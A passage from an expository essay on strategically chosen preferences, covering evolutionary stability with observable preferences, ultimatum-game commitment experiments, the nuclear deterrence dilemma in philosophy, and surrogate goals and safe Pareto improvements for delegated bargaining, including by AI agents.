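When *p* is zero, only Nash equilibria of the base game can be stable. Any other outcome can be invaded by an individual who maximises the concrete payoff, because nobody can treat that individual differently for doing so. When *p* is 1, or close enough to it, a stable outcome in which everyone takes the same definite action must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give everyone more if they all used it.

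Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma shows how little visibility it takes to upset an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose everyone defects, and a few newcomers arrive who cooperate when they recognise one another and otherwise defect. (Somebody who was indifferent between all outcomes could behave like this.) The newcomers get 1 from the original population, as everyone else does. When two of them meet, each recognises the other with probability *p*, and with Ann and Ben's payoffs each gets on average

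3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*².

This is more than 1 whenever *p* is positive. Even if people recognise each other only one time in ten, the newcomers get 1.29 from each other and gradually spread. Robson called this trick a secret handshake.

Cooperation needs much better visibility to last. Suppose everyone cooperates except with a partner they recognise as a defector. A newcomer who always defects gets 1 if his partner recognises him, which happens with probability *p*, and 5 if not, so he averages 5 − 4*p*. Cooperators get 3 from each other, so he does better than they do if *p* is below one half. When people recognise each other only occasionally, neither universal defection nor this kind of universal cooperation is stable.

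Tu and Juang extend the analysis to separate populations with different roles, such as buyers and sellers. They also find that mutual defection can be unstable at any positive *p*. But slightly imperfect visibility weakens the pressure towards efficiency more than it does in a single population. An outcome may survive even if a change would benefit one side without harming the other. Only outcomes that could be improved for everyone are sure to disappear.

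Even when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, selection can favour cooperative ones if individuals tend to meet their own kind, as relatives and neighbours do. If rare cooperators meet each other with probability *r* and otherwise meet defectors, they get 3*r* on average, which is more than the defectors' 1 if *r* is above one third. Heller and Mohlin cite such models but assume random matching in their own, to isolate the effect of seeing preferences.

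In one model, the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. Each individual has a utility function and a level of sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from fitness. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. The deceiver then sees the other's preferences perfectly and can make the other believe whatever about the deceiver's next action benefits the deceiver most. If the deception fails, or if both have the same level, each sees the other's preferences.

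Heller and Mohlin find that, in almost all games, a stable population must play efficiently, which they define as maximising the total payoff, even when individuals can deceive each other. Newcomers of equal sophistication could invade an inefficient population through a "secret handshake", recognising each other and playing efficiently together.

Whether efficient behaviour is stable depends on how much payoff people give up to become sophisticated enough to deceive others. For each level of sophistication above the lowest, this loss can be divided by the chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. If opponents can punish a deviation, an efficient outcome is stable when the gain from deviating is less than the smallest of these ratios, and unstable when it is greater. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose the only useful level of sophistication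 lowers a player's payoff by 0.5. If deception succeeds one time in five, the ratio is 2.5 and cooperation is stable, because a deceiver would gain 0.4 on average and lose 0.5. If it succeeds two times in five, the ratio is 1.25 and deceivers can invade.

This makes the dispute between Frank and his critics more precise. Showing that some people can fake honesty doesn't settle it, because the drawbacks of faking may outweigh its benefits. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that equally sophisticated people read each other correctly. If a clever cheat could also fool other clever people, newcomers would find it harder to recognise one another, and the secret handshake would be less reliable. Heller and Mohlin relax this assumption only in an extension of the model.

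### Delegates in bargaining experiments

In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and the responder accepts or rejects. If both care only about money, the responder accepts almost anything, so he can gain a lot from a visible commitment to reject low offers. Experimenters have let some players make such commitments by hiring a delegate with a pay scheme, which is close to adopting a utility function, and others by binding themselves directly to an action.

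In Fershtman and Gneezy's (2001) *Strategic Delegation*, either the proposer or the responder had a delegate, whose pay scheme the other side could see in some treatments but not in others. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, report that delegates with visible pay schemes benefited whichever side sent them. When the pay scheme was hidden, using a delegate reduced the responder's share. Fershtman and Gneezy explain that proposers expected a responder's delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer.

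The contrast between visible and hidden schemes supports the theory's claim that observability matters. But proposers did not draw the inference that Koçkesen and Ok recommend, since they assumed that a delegate with an unknown contract was weak. This is weaker evidence against Koçkesen and Ok's argument if the experimenters imposed the delegates, as Chlaß and Miettinen describe, because a delegate the responder didn't choose is no evidence of the responder's intentions.

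Fershtman and Gneezy also found that proposers got a larger share by using a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, because a proposer already makes a final offer and has nothing further to commit to. Perhaps responders were reluctant to punish a low offer when the person making it was only doing a job. Whatever the reason, a gain from delegation isn't by itself evidence that the delegate's preferences worked as a commitment.

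The experiment also tests chosen preferences only to the extent that the delegates followed the incentives in their pay, and Huck and colleagues' managers only partly did.

### Binding oneself to reject an offer

Chlaß and Miettinen removed the delegate and let players commit themselves to actions. They had 288 students in Jena bargain over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If bargaining failed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. A third of the students played the ordinary game, in which the responder set a minimum that the proposer couldn't see. In the second version, the responder first announced a binding minimum, and the computer blocked any lower offer. In the third version, both players announced binding minimums at the same time.

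A selfish responder who can commit should demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer the 2 she would get anyway, but no responder did. Their minimums averaged about 6.4 euros by the experimenters' estimate, and the most common was 6, an equal split. Proposers in the ordinary game, whose position was just as strong, were much greedier. Seven of them demanded 10 euros or more for themselves, 39 times in all.

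When both players could commit, the proposer should have waited, because she could then match the minimum the responder had chosen. Proposers committed anyway, and by the last rounds nearly everyone in both roles demanded 5 or 6 euros.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Responder's minimum when only the responder commits | 10 euros | about 6 euros |
| Payoffs when only the responder commits | responder 10, proposer 2 | roughly equal |
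| Proposer's minimum when both commit | 2 euros or less | usually 5 or 6 euros in late rounds |
| Chance of agreement, compared with the ordinary game | no difference | 21 to 26 percentage points higher in the last round |

By the last round, commitment had raised responders' earnings by an estimated 2.3 to 2.4 euros compared with the ordinary game. Proposers earned about as much as proposers who faced no commitment. The responders' gain therefore came mainly from reaching agreement more often, whereas in the theory they gain by taking money from the proposers.

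Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that a dislike of unequal payoffs fully explains this, because it should have restrained the proposers in the ordinary game as much as it restrained the committed responders. They favour explanations in which people also care about how much freedom each side leaves the other. A responder who demands 10 leaves the proposer with no real choice and may expect her to retaliate by letting the bargain fail.

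These students faced none of the difficulties discussed above, because their partners saw each commitment exactly and nobody could renegotiate or fake it. Responders still claimed so little, which is evidence about how people use the power to commit. But the experiment didn't test whether people would adopt new preferences or whether others would recognise them. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) has the same limit. In that experiment, proposers set bounds on the offers an intermediary could make for them, which restricted his actions without changing his preferences.

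A 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, comes closer to a choice of preferences. Responders announced a minimum and chose the penalty they would pay for accepting less. A responder who demands 6 euros with a penalty of 3 will still accept an offer of 5, because 2 euros is better than nothing. With a penalty of 6, he would rather reject it. He can accept in both cases, and the penalty changes only his payoff from accepting, as with Schelling's bet on the house.

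Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the threat credible. Yet responders often chose penalties too small to do this, even though proposers could see the penalty and work out that the responder would give way.

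## Whether it is rational to adopt a preference for strategic reasons and act on it

A large penalty for accepting a low offer gives a responder good reason to reject it. If he has only made himself want to reject it, he would lose nothing by accepting, and by his original preferences he should. So even if other players can see his new preferences perfectly, it isn't obvious that a rational person could adopt them and then act on them.

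### The deterrence dilemma

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with an example from nuclear strategy. A nation wants to minimize harm to everyone, including its enemies. One enemy will attack unless it believes that the nation would retaliate, and it is good at detecting bluffs. An attack does 50 units of harm, and retaliation does another 50 (figures adapted from MacIntosh 1992, *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*).

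| | Chance of attack | Harm if the enemy attacks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation that would not retaliate | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Nation that would retaliate | 1% | 100 | 1 |

Before any attack, the nation does much better if it is disposed to retaliate. It would still do better even if the disposition only reduced the chance of attack to 49 per cent. But once the enemy has attacked, retaliation raises the harm from 50 to 100 and prevents nothing, because nobody will be left to deter. By its original preferences, the nation should become disposed to retaliate but not retaliate if it is attacked.

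Athens faces this problem only if Brussels refuses to pay, but an aggressive firm faces it constantly because it always has to forgo some profit.

Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, sets out the dilemma as three claims that cannot all be true: retaliating after an attack would be irrational; forming the intention to retaliate is rational, because nothing else reliably prevents the attack; and intending an act is irrational if the act itself would be irrational.

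MacIntosh reports that the philosopher Mark Vorobej denies that the nation can rationally intend to retaliate. After an attack, the best intention is to refrain, so both retaliating and intending to retaliate are irrational. On this view, a rational nation has to expect 50 units of harm, while a vengeful one would expect only 1.

Few real situations meet the conditions of the dilemma. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, points out that it doesn't arise if a bluff or an automatic device would deter the enemy just as well, or if retaliation might still do some good. He thinks actual nuclear deterrence doesn't meet the conditions, because no commander could know after an attack that there was nothing left to protect, and an intention to strike back only if it might help would be enough to deter any enemy.

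### Gauthier, Lewis and Parfit on acting as one planned

David Gauthier, whose constrained maximiser cooperates with others like itself, argued in a 1984 paper that retaliation can be rational because an act is rational if it expresses an intention that it was rational to adopt. The nation can have the safety only if it would retaliate, and it accepted the small risk of having to do so to get that safety. Agents who judge each act separately do worse, by their own standards, than agents who judge whole policies and then follow them. Gauthier thinks anyone who accepts the policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires.

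Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, takes a similar view of morality, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. But he draws the opposite conclusion about deterrence. According to Kavka, he thinks it is wrong even to form the intention to retaliate against civilians.

Lewis argues that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He therefore accepts that it may be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior".

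Derek Parfit defended the same possibility in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, using an example based on Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

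Another of Parfit's examples is closer to the deterrence dilemma. Two people share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which he uses to make the other work for him. The victim frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. By Gauthier's principle, it would be rational for the victim to refuse and die, because it was rational for him to become someone who would. Parfit thinks that refusing would clearly be irrational.

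Gauthier could reply that the victim would still be a slave if he hadn't been ready to refuse. This is a good reason to become ready to refuse, as Parfit accepts, but it isn't a reason to die for a coconut. Parfit and Lewis seem to have the stronger argument. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour also think that Gauthier's reasoning makes sense only if some precommitment ensures that the retaliator will carry out its threats.

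Gauthier later changed his position, and in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) he says that his argument sometimes departs significantly from the 1984 paper. According to MacIntosh (2013), the later theory is meant to make it rational to fulfil assurances but not threats. Roughly, an agent should do as it planned only if it will still end up better off than if it had never made the plan. Suppose Ben cooperates because Ann has sincerely assured him that she will too. Ann gets 3 if she keeps her word. Without the assurance, both would have defected and she would have got 1. A nation that retaliates ends up with 100 units of harm, whereas there would have been 50 if it had never made the threat.

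### Whether a rational agent can form the intention

If retaliation would be irrational, the nation may not be able to intend it. Kavka argues that a rational agent's intentions follow its view of the reasons for acting, and the nation knows that after an attack it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. It can pledge to retaliate, but that would only be an attempt to form the intention. A vengeful nation could form it easily, because it would want to retaliate whatever the harm to others.

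Kavka is mainly concerned with morality. The nation in his example knows that retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so it can intend to retaliate only by becoming less good or less rational. He concludes that a good agent might have a duty to try to corrupt itself, which it would have to do indirectly, through something like a programme of re-education. He compares such an agent to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college in the hope that the other students' habits will rub off on him.

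In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) considers a further obstacle. If being rational requires more than serving one's ends effectively, a rational agent may be unable to have senseless and destructive revenge as an end.

### Changing the preference itself

MacIntosh agrees with Kavka that a rational agent can't intend to act against its own preferences. His solution is for the nation to change its preferences. At first it prefers the least possible harm in all circumstances. It can best satisfy that preference by replacing it with a new one, which is for the least harm except after an attack, when the nation prefers to retaliate. If the enemy attacks anyway, the nation now prefers to retaliate. At each point, it does what best satisfies the preferences it has at that time.

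One objection is that the nation wants to retaliate only as a means of preventing an attack, so it should lose the preference once an attack happens. MacIntosh replies that this confuses the reason for having a preference with what is preferred. A widow may take up gardening to distract herself from grief, come to love it for its own sake, and carry on after the grief has faded. The nation must likewise come to want retaliation for its own sake. If it wanted retaliation only as a means to peace, the enemy would know that the nation would lose interest as soon as peace had failed.

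The reply identifies the kind of preference the nation needs, but such a preference can still lead to pointless harm. Suppose the nation learns after an attack that the enemy had been bound to attack whatever the nation preferred. MacIntosh therefore refines his proposal. The nation should want to retaliate only against attackers whom its readiness to retaliate would have deterred. (By this he means that it would have made them less likely to attack, so an attack doesn't prove that the attacker was beyond deterring.)

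The next table gives an example. There is now a 10 per cent chance that the enemy is bound to attack. Otherwise it behaves as before.

| Preference the nation adopts | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Never retaliate | 50 |
| Retaliate against every attacker | 10.9 |
| Retaliate only against attackers it could have deterred | 5.9 |

The refinement reduces expected harm by 5 units because the nation no longer adds 50 units of harm in the one case in ten where it could not have prevented the attack. The nation benefits only if it can find out which kind of enemy attacked.

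MacIntosh also assumes that the enemy can't choose whether it can be deterred. If it could, it might make itself unable to turn back, attack, and escape retaliation because the nation could not have deterred it. To prevent this, the nation would also have to want to retaliate against enemies that had deliberately made themselves impossible to deter.

### Is the agent a slave to its new preference?

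After an attack, the new preference works against the aim that led the nation to adopt it. The nation might seem no freer than if it had handed the decision to a machine. Lewis raises a related worry in a note. If the nation implants a desire that doesn't fit its other desires, acting on that desire is rational only in a minimal sense, because it doesn't serve the nation's desires as a whole.

MacIntosh accepts that it would be irrational to act on one desire against the balance of the others. But the nation in his example changes its whole ranking, so that after an attack it prefers retaliation to preventing further harm, all things considered. It willingly chose the new ranking and willingly retaliates. He adds that it has no reason to regret the change, since it now judges by its new values.

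The lack of regret is weak evidence, because someone who has been brainwashed may not regret it either. MacIntosh has a better argument, which is that the nation's original preferences favored the change. When Kavka calls the change a corruption, MacIntosh asks by what standard. The only standard available is the original preferences, and those favored their own replacement. But the original nation would have approved of becoming a retaliator while still judging any retaliation this led to a disaster.

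### Can anyone adopt a preference at will?

Most people can't start wanting something just because wanting it would be useful. Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. Someone offers you a million dollars if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. If you have that intention tonight, you get the money whether or not you drink the toxin. But you know that by tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it, which makes it hard to intend to.

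MacIntosh thinks you should come to want to drink the toxin. On his view, you should change your preferences as little as possible, so that you want only nausea that you had to intend in order to get the million, not nausea in general. He thinks a perfectly rational agent who sees that a preference would be useful would come to have it without an act of will, just as people who see rain come to believe that it is raining without deciding to.

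This comparison is questionable because wet streets are evidence of rain, whereas the usefulness of wanting to retaliate is not evidence that retaliation is worth wanting. If someone offered you money to believe that it was raining, you might wish you could believe it, but the offer wouldn't convince you. MacIntosh replies that beliefs must fit the evidence, while no similar standard forbids changing a basic preference because the change would be useful. This is plausible if things are valuable only because people prefer them. If some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants, adopting a useful preference for something bad looks much more like believing something for money. MacIntosh argues that his solution would work even then, because the value of deterring the enemy would make retaliation itself preferable. That is harder to accept, since a preference may be useful even when the thing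 preferred is bad.

MacIntosh concedes that real people may be unable to change in this way, and that they would be foolish to sign a contract for a house expecting to win the million. They could still try to change by slower means, such as conditioning, and should do so if the gain would outweigh the harm. In the original dilemma, the nation could accept up to 49 units of harm in exchange for becoming a retaliator. Kavka and MacIntosh therefore largely agree about what a real agent should do, but disagree about whether a perfectly rational one could change without these slower means.

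### Does a player have a second utility function to choose?

All these positions assume that an agent can have one utility function now and another later. Many game theorists would object that a player's utility function already includes everything that motivates the player. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues that utility should represent "effective preference", the preference that determines what the player chooses. The description of each outcome must then include everything that matters to the player. If Athens would refuse austerity whatever the consequences to keep its election promise, the payoffs under which it gives way were never its real payoffs, so it has no second utility function to adopt.

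Beckmann thinks Gauthier's constrained maximisation conflicts with orthodox game theory for related reasons. If an agent cooperates in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma, either it prefers to cooperate, and so isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, or it is acting against its preferences, which this interpretation of utility doesn't allow.

The objection is correct that a player cannot have two utility functions at once, but the two-stage construction only requires a player to have one when it chooses its preferences and another when it plays. MacIntosh's nation satisfies Beckmann's requirement because it never acts against what it prefers at the time, whereas Gauthier's nation violates it by retaliating while it still wants the least harm.

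The objection is stronger if preferences are only a way of describing behaviour. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, report that economists have commonly taken this view. On this view, "she prefers tea to coffee" means only that she never chooses coffee when she could have tea. Saying that Athens refuses austerity because its preferences have hardened would then explain nothing. Strohmaier and Messerli hold instead that preferences are mental states that cause choices. If so, a preference can change before anyone acts on it, and other players can respond to the change.

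They also distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. If you learn that the lottery ticket in someone's left hand is the winning one, you will want that ticket, but only because you already wanted to win. The nation's wish to retaliate isn't derived in this way, because the nation has learned nothing that makes retaliation a good means of reducing harm. The change MacIntosh describes is therefore a change in fundamental preferences.

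A complete change of preferences makes it less clear who benefits. The owner of an aggressive firm still wants profit and can measure it. After MacIntosh's change, there may be nobody left in the nation who judges retaliation by the old standard. His advice to change as little as possible reduces this difficulty, because a prevented attack counts as a gain under both the old and new rankings, which differ only on what to do if deterrence fails.

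### Preferences that depend on how the game is played

If outcomes must include everything that matters to a player, they may have to include how the other players behaved. Megiddo (2001) argues in *Formation of Preferences and Strategical Analysis* that players' preferences therefore can't always be settled before the game has been analysed.

He starts with a simple case, given here with invented amounts. Clara can split $100 equally with Daniel, or she can let him choose between nothing for either of them and $99 for her with $1 for him. If she refuses to split the money, Daniel may be angry enough to choose nothing. In a second game, Clara can end the game with nothing for either of them, or she can let Daniel choose between the equal split and $99 for her with $1 for him. The same three divisions are possible, but Daniel now has no reason to rank the $1 below nothing. Ordinary game theory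 can handle this by treating a dollar received after an insult as a different outcome from a dollar received without one.

This remedy fails when the option someone turned down is itself a complicated game. Suppose Clara can visit Daniel in the country or in town, and in either place he can be a generous host or a mean one. He feels generous only if she gave up a generous welcome in the other place. How he treats her in the country therefore depends on how he would have treated her in town, which in turn depends on how he would have treated her in the country. Game theorists normally solve a game by working backwards from its end, but here they can't solve either visit first.

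Megiddo proposes looking for preferences and strategies that are consistent with each other. Let *u* be the players' utility functions, each taken from a set that is plausible for that player, and let σ be their strategies. A revision map φ describes how the players would re-evaluate the outcomes once they saw everyone's strategies. A solution is a pair (*u*, σ) in which σ is a Nash equilibrium of the game with utilities *u*, and

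*u* = φ(*u*, σ).

Given these strategies, no player then has a reason to change its preferences. Mathematicians call such a pair a fixed point because applying the map leaves it unchanged.

Clara's visit has two solutions in which Daniel behaves in a definite way, one where he is generous in both places and one where he is mean in both. As with chosen preferences, the theory doesn't determine which to expect.

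The existence of a fixed point, which Megiddo calls obvious, requires more assumptions than he states. Suppose Daniel is touched if Clara gives up a generous welcome in town to visit the country, but offended if she gives up a generous welcome in the country to visit town. If he would be generous in the country, he would be mean in town. But then she would give up nothing by coming to the country, so he would be mean there too, which would make him generous in town and therefore generous in the country. If he can only feel generous or mean, and always acts as he feels, there is no fixed point. If his feelings can vary by degrees and change smoothly with his expected behaviour, there is a fixed point at which he is torn in both places and equally likely to be generous or mean.

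MacIntosh's refined preference raises a similar problem, because how much the nation wants to retaliate depends on what the attacker would have done in other circumstances. But Megiddo's argument matters most for the other player. In the Greek example, Brussels gives aid to a hardened Athens because it gains 1 from giving it. This assumes that Brussels's preferences stay the same when it sees what Athens has done. If Brussels resents giving in to a government that hardened its preferences to exploit it, and the resentment lowers the value of giving aid by more than 1, Brussels will withhold the aid. Greece will then default, and Athens will get 0.

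Athens might avoid this reaction if Brussels thought Athens had adopted its new preferences for another reason, such as sincere conviction. Chlaß and Miettinen's responders may have feared a similar reaction when they demanded so little.

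## Adopting a substitute goal so that conflict does less harm

Athens risked a hostile reaction because it hardened its preferences at Brussels's expense. A player can also change what it wants in a way that takes nothing from the other side. It then bargains as it would have before, but failing to agree does less damage.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. Alice therefore adopts a strong preference that nobody make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

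Preventing the sphere is a surrogate goal, a harmless new goal that an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent first cared about. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea there in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's post named it.

### Deflecting a threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. A woman threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a rival's business unless he leaves the local market. The rival has an AI agent decide for him, and he has told it to treat her burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertisements.

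Suppose that leaving the market would cost him $300 and bring her $300, that the advertisements would do him $1,000 of harm, and that his agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats of either kind. (These figures are invented.)

| | Her average gain | His average loss |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens to run the advertisements | $140 | $580 |
| She threatens to burn the money | $140 | $180 |

He loses the market just as often, but refusing no longer costs him anything. She does equally well with either threat, so she has no reason yet to choose the harmless one. He could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to yield to the threat of advertisements. If it gave in 59 per cent of the time, she would gain only $136 from that threat. But if she had never heard of his surrogate goal and threatened the advertisements, his average loss would rise to $587.

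The threatener also has to believe the change is real. If Bob thinks Alice is only pretending to mind about spheres, he will threaten her life as before. Baumann points out that she is then no worse off than if she hadn't changed, because she still cares about her life and responds to such threats as she always did. But once she has changed, she has a reason to keep her new goal secret, since anyone who knows about it can use it against her. So it will be easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

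Alice would waste effort on a substitute goal that everyday events affected, so Baumann suggests choosing something very rare, or a concern that she has only when somebody is threatening her. She should also mind larger spheres more, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a larger one. If she cared only whether a sphere existed, he might threaten her life as well.

Baumann also thinks a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. Alice would face more extortion if it made them more attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish her for adopting it, and they would target her original goal, since that is what she cares about when she decides whether to adopt the surrogate.

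The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, doubts that the new goal would last. Once Alice really cares about spheres, she has the same reason to protect them with a second surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them to threaten her. Baumann replies that she could also come to care about keeping her new values. A commenter on his post suggests choosing an event that sometimes happens naturally, so that she has a reason other than threats to keep caring about it. That would help the goal last, but it conflicts with Baumann's advice to choose something that almost never happens.

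### The Demand Game

A surrogate goal can also reduce the harm from a conflict in which neither side is simply the victim. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission. The commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

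| | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland refrains, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland demands, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise armies. That leaves them in the top left quarter of the table, which is a game of Chicken where war follows if both make demands.

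If the parliaments knew how their commissions would play, they could agree on a peaceful outcome that was better for both. But each may expect the other's commission to back down, or have no idea what will happen. Even a parliament that expected to lose might claim otherwise to get better terms.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose an agreement that doesn't depend on these expectations. Both parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army. They also tell them to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then play this game:

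| | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, no army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, no army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the numbers from the top left quarter of the first table, so the commissions should bargain as they would have with armies. Where they would have gone to war, both now demand the desert without armies. The commissions regard this as a disaster, but each country actually gets 1. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got before.

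If the commissions play the mixed equilibrium, for example, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. Without the agreement, they go to war one time in sixteen and each country gets 0.75 on average, compared with 1 under the agreement. The parliaments don't need to know how the commissions will play, because the agreement is at least as good for both countries in every case.

In the earlier examples, players adopted preferences to make others act differently. Athens wanted Brussels to pay, and owners wanted their rivals to sell less. The parliaments, by contrast, adopt theirs so that everyone will keep acting as before. A country that would have backed down without the agreement still backs down and loses the desert, so the agreement doesn't strengthen the weaker side's bargaining position or weaken the stronger side's. The stronger side therefore has no reason to resist it for fear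 of losing bargaining power.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the delegates play under their new instructions. Π(Γ) stands for whatever outcome the delegates would reach in Γ, and *u* gives the concrete payoffs of all the players. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

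In words, every player must be at least as well off as it would have been, not just on average but for certain.

The instructions have to be conditional, because if Aliceland gave up its army unconditionally, Bobbesia could send one and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to play the unarmed game if the other's instruction is the same, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. If Bobbesia gave any other instruction, it could get at most 0, which is the least it gets under the agreement. The two instructions are a program equilibrium, like the matching programs that made Ann and Ben cooperate. In Sen's and Raub's proposals, by contrast, the new preferences are themselves the commitment to cooperate.

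Each side must also be able to read the other's instructions before the delegates act. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) extends the idea to commitments that others can verify only after the game.

### Why the delegates should play both games alike

Two assumptions support the claim that the commissions will behave as before. The first is that delegates never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action from a game doesn't change how they play the rest of it, so the parliaments can ignore the unarmed actions when they consider the original game.

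Second, delegates play games of the same structure in the same way, once the dominated actions are gone. Two games have the same structure if their actions can be paired so that each player's utilities in one game are a positive multiple of its utilities in the other, plus a constant:

*u*ᵢ(*a*) = λᵢ*u*′ᵢ(Φ(*a*)) + *c*ᵢ.

Here Φ pairs each outcome *a* of the first game with an outcome of the second. In the Demand Game, every λᵢ is 1 and every *c*ᵢ is 0.

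Oesterheld and Conitzer show that delegates could satisfy both assumptions by imagining that each delegate owns a book with a page for every possible structure. The delegate crosses out the dominated actions, finds the page for the structure that remains, and plays the action recommended there. The advice may be good or bad, and it may differ between two delegates' books, but a delegate who follows a book will play the armed and unarmed games in the same way.

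Either assumption can fail. Delegates who can make commitments of their own, or who meet repeatedly, may have good reason to play a dominated action. Under the second assumption, the names of the actions don't matter, although Schelling showed that people often coordinate on whatever stands out. A commission may find it easier to send a president than to send tanks, even if its instructions put the same value on a clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that any context that affects the decision should count as part of the game. That protects the assumption but limits it to fewer games. The assumption is more plausible for software that responds only to the numbers than for a commission of people.

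### When only one side changes its instructions

Sometimes one player can make a safe Pareto improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots, with different owners, that share a resource. Robot 1 can use it properly or steal from it, and Robot 2 can guard it or leave it open. Stealing is dominant for Robot 1, so Robot 2 guards the resource, and the first owner gets 1 while the second gets 2. If the first owner commits her robot not to steal, Robot 2 will leave the resource open and each owner will get 4. She gains in much the same way as the baker with an aversion to selling margarine.

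Now suppose that the robots must also choose between two projects. Each owner prefers a different project, but the robots work better together. If the first owner only forbade theft, that would change how much her robot gains from the two projects. The second owner might then worry that the robots would be more likely to choose the project he likes less.

She can prevent this by telling her robot to value the projects exactly as it would if it were stealing and Robot 2 were guarding. Her robot then assigns a value of 4 to both robots working on Project 1, 2 to both working on Project 2, and 1 to splitting up. The second owner doesn't change his robot's instructions, and he gets 1 more than before in every case. The robots should therefore choose the projects they would have chosen anyway, and neither owner loses.

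A player who can commit unilaterally might prefer to commit her robot to Project 1 and take the Stackelberg outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is often the right way to see the situation, but point out that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off, as people do when they reject low offers in ultimatum games. A safe improvement doesn't leave the other side worse off, so it gives them no such reason to retaliate.

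### Finding an improvement

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement that follows from the two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed improvement is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one in every large game, and most computer scientists doubt that any such method exists. The problem is much easier if the players can give their delegates new options that lead to any payoffs possible in the original game.

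*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers somebody who chooses which game others will play. Suppose a friend of two players can either have them play Chicken or give them $5 each. She can't tell which is better for them without predicting who will swerve. But she may be able to compare two versions of Chicken. If the second doubles every payoff of the first and adds 4, the two have the same structure, so the players should play them alike. As long as every payoff in the first is above −4, both players are certain to do better in the second.

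If she knows how outcomes in one game correspond to those in a second, and how those in the second correspond to outcomes in a third, she can also compare the first game with the third. When she may make any assumptions about which outcomes correspond, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. This means that a counterexample can be checked quickly, but there may be no quick way to confirm that a game is a safe improvement.

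Under a class of natural assumptions that includes the two above, however, linking comparisons finds every safe improvement for any finite list of games in polynomial time. The parliaments' problem is still hard because they have no such list and can create far too many games by choosing actions and utilities for their commissions.

Players can also make conflict less harmful without adopting new preferences. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes players who first commit to actions and payments that depend on what they will write down in a "token game". They then play the token game, in which the moves they write down have no effect by themselves. In one example, two players face a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0, so the second would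 never choose it, but they can agree that he will concede and then share the 8.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
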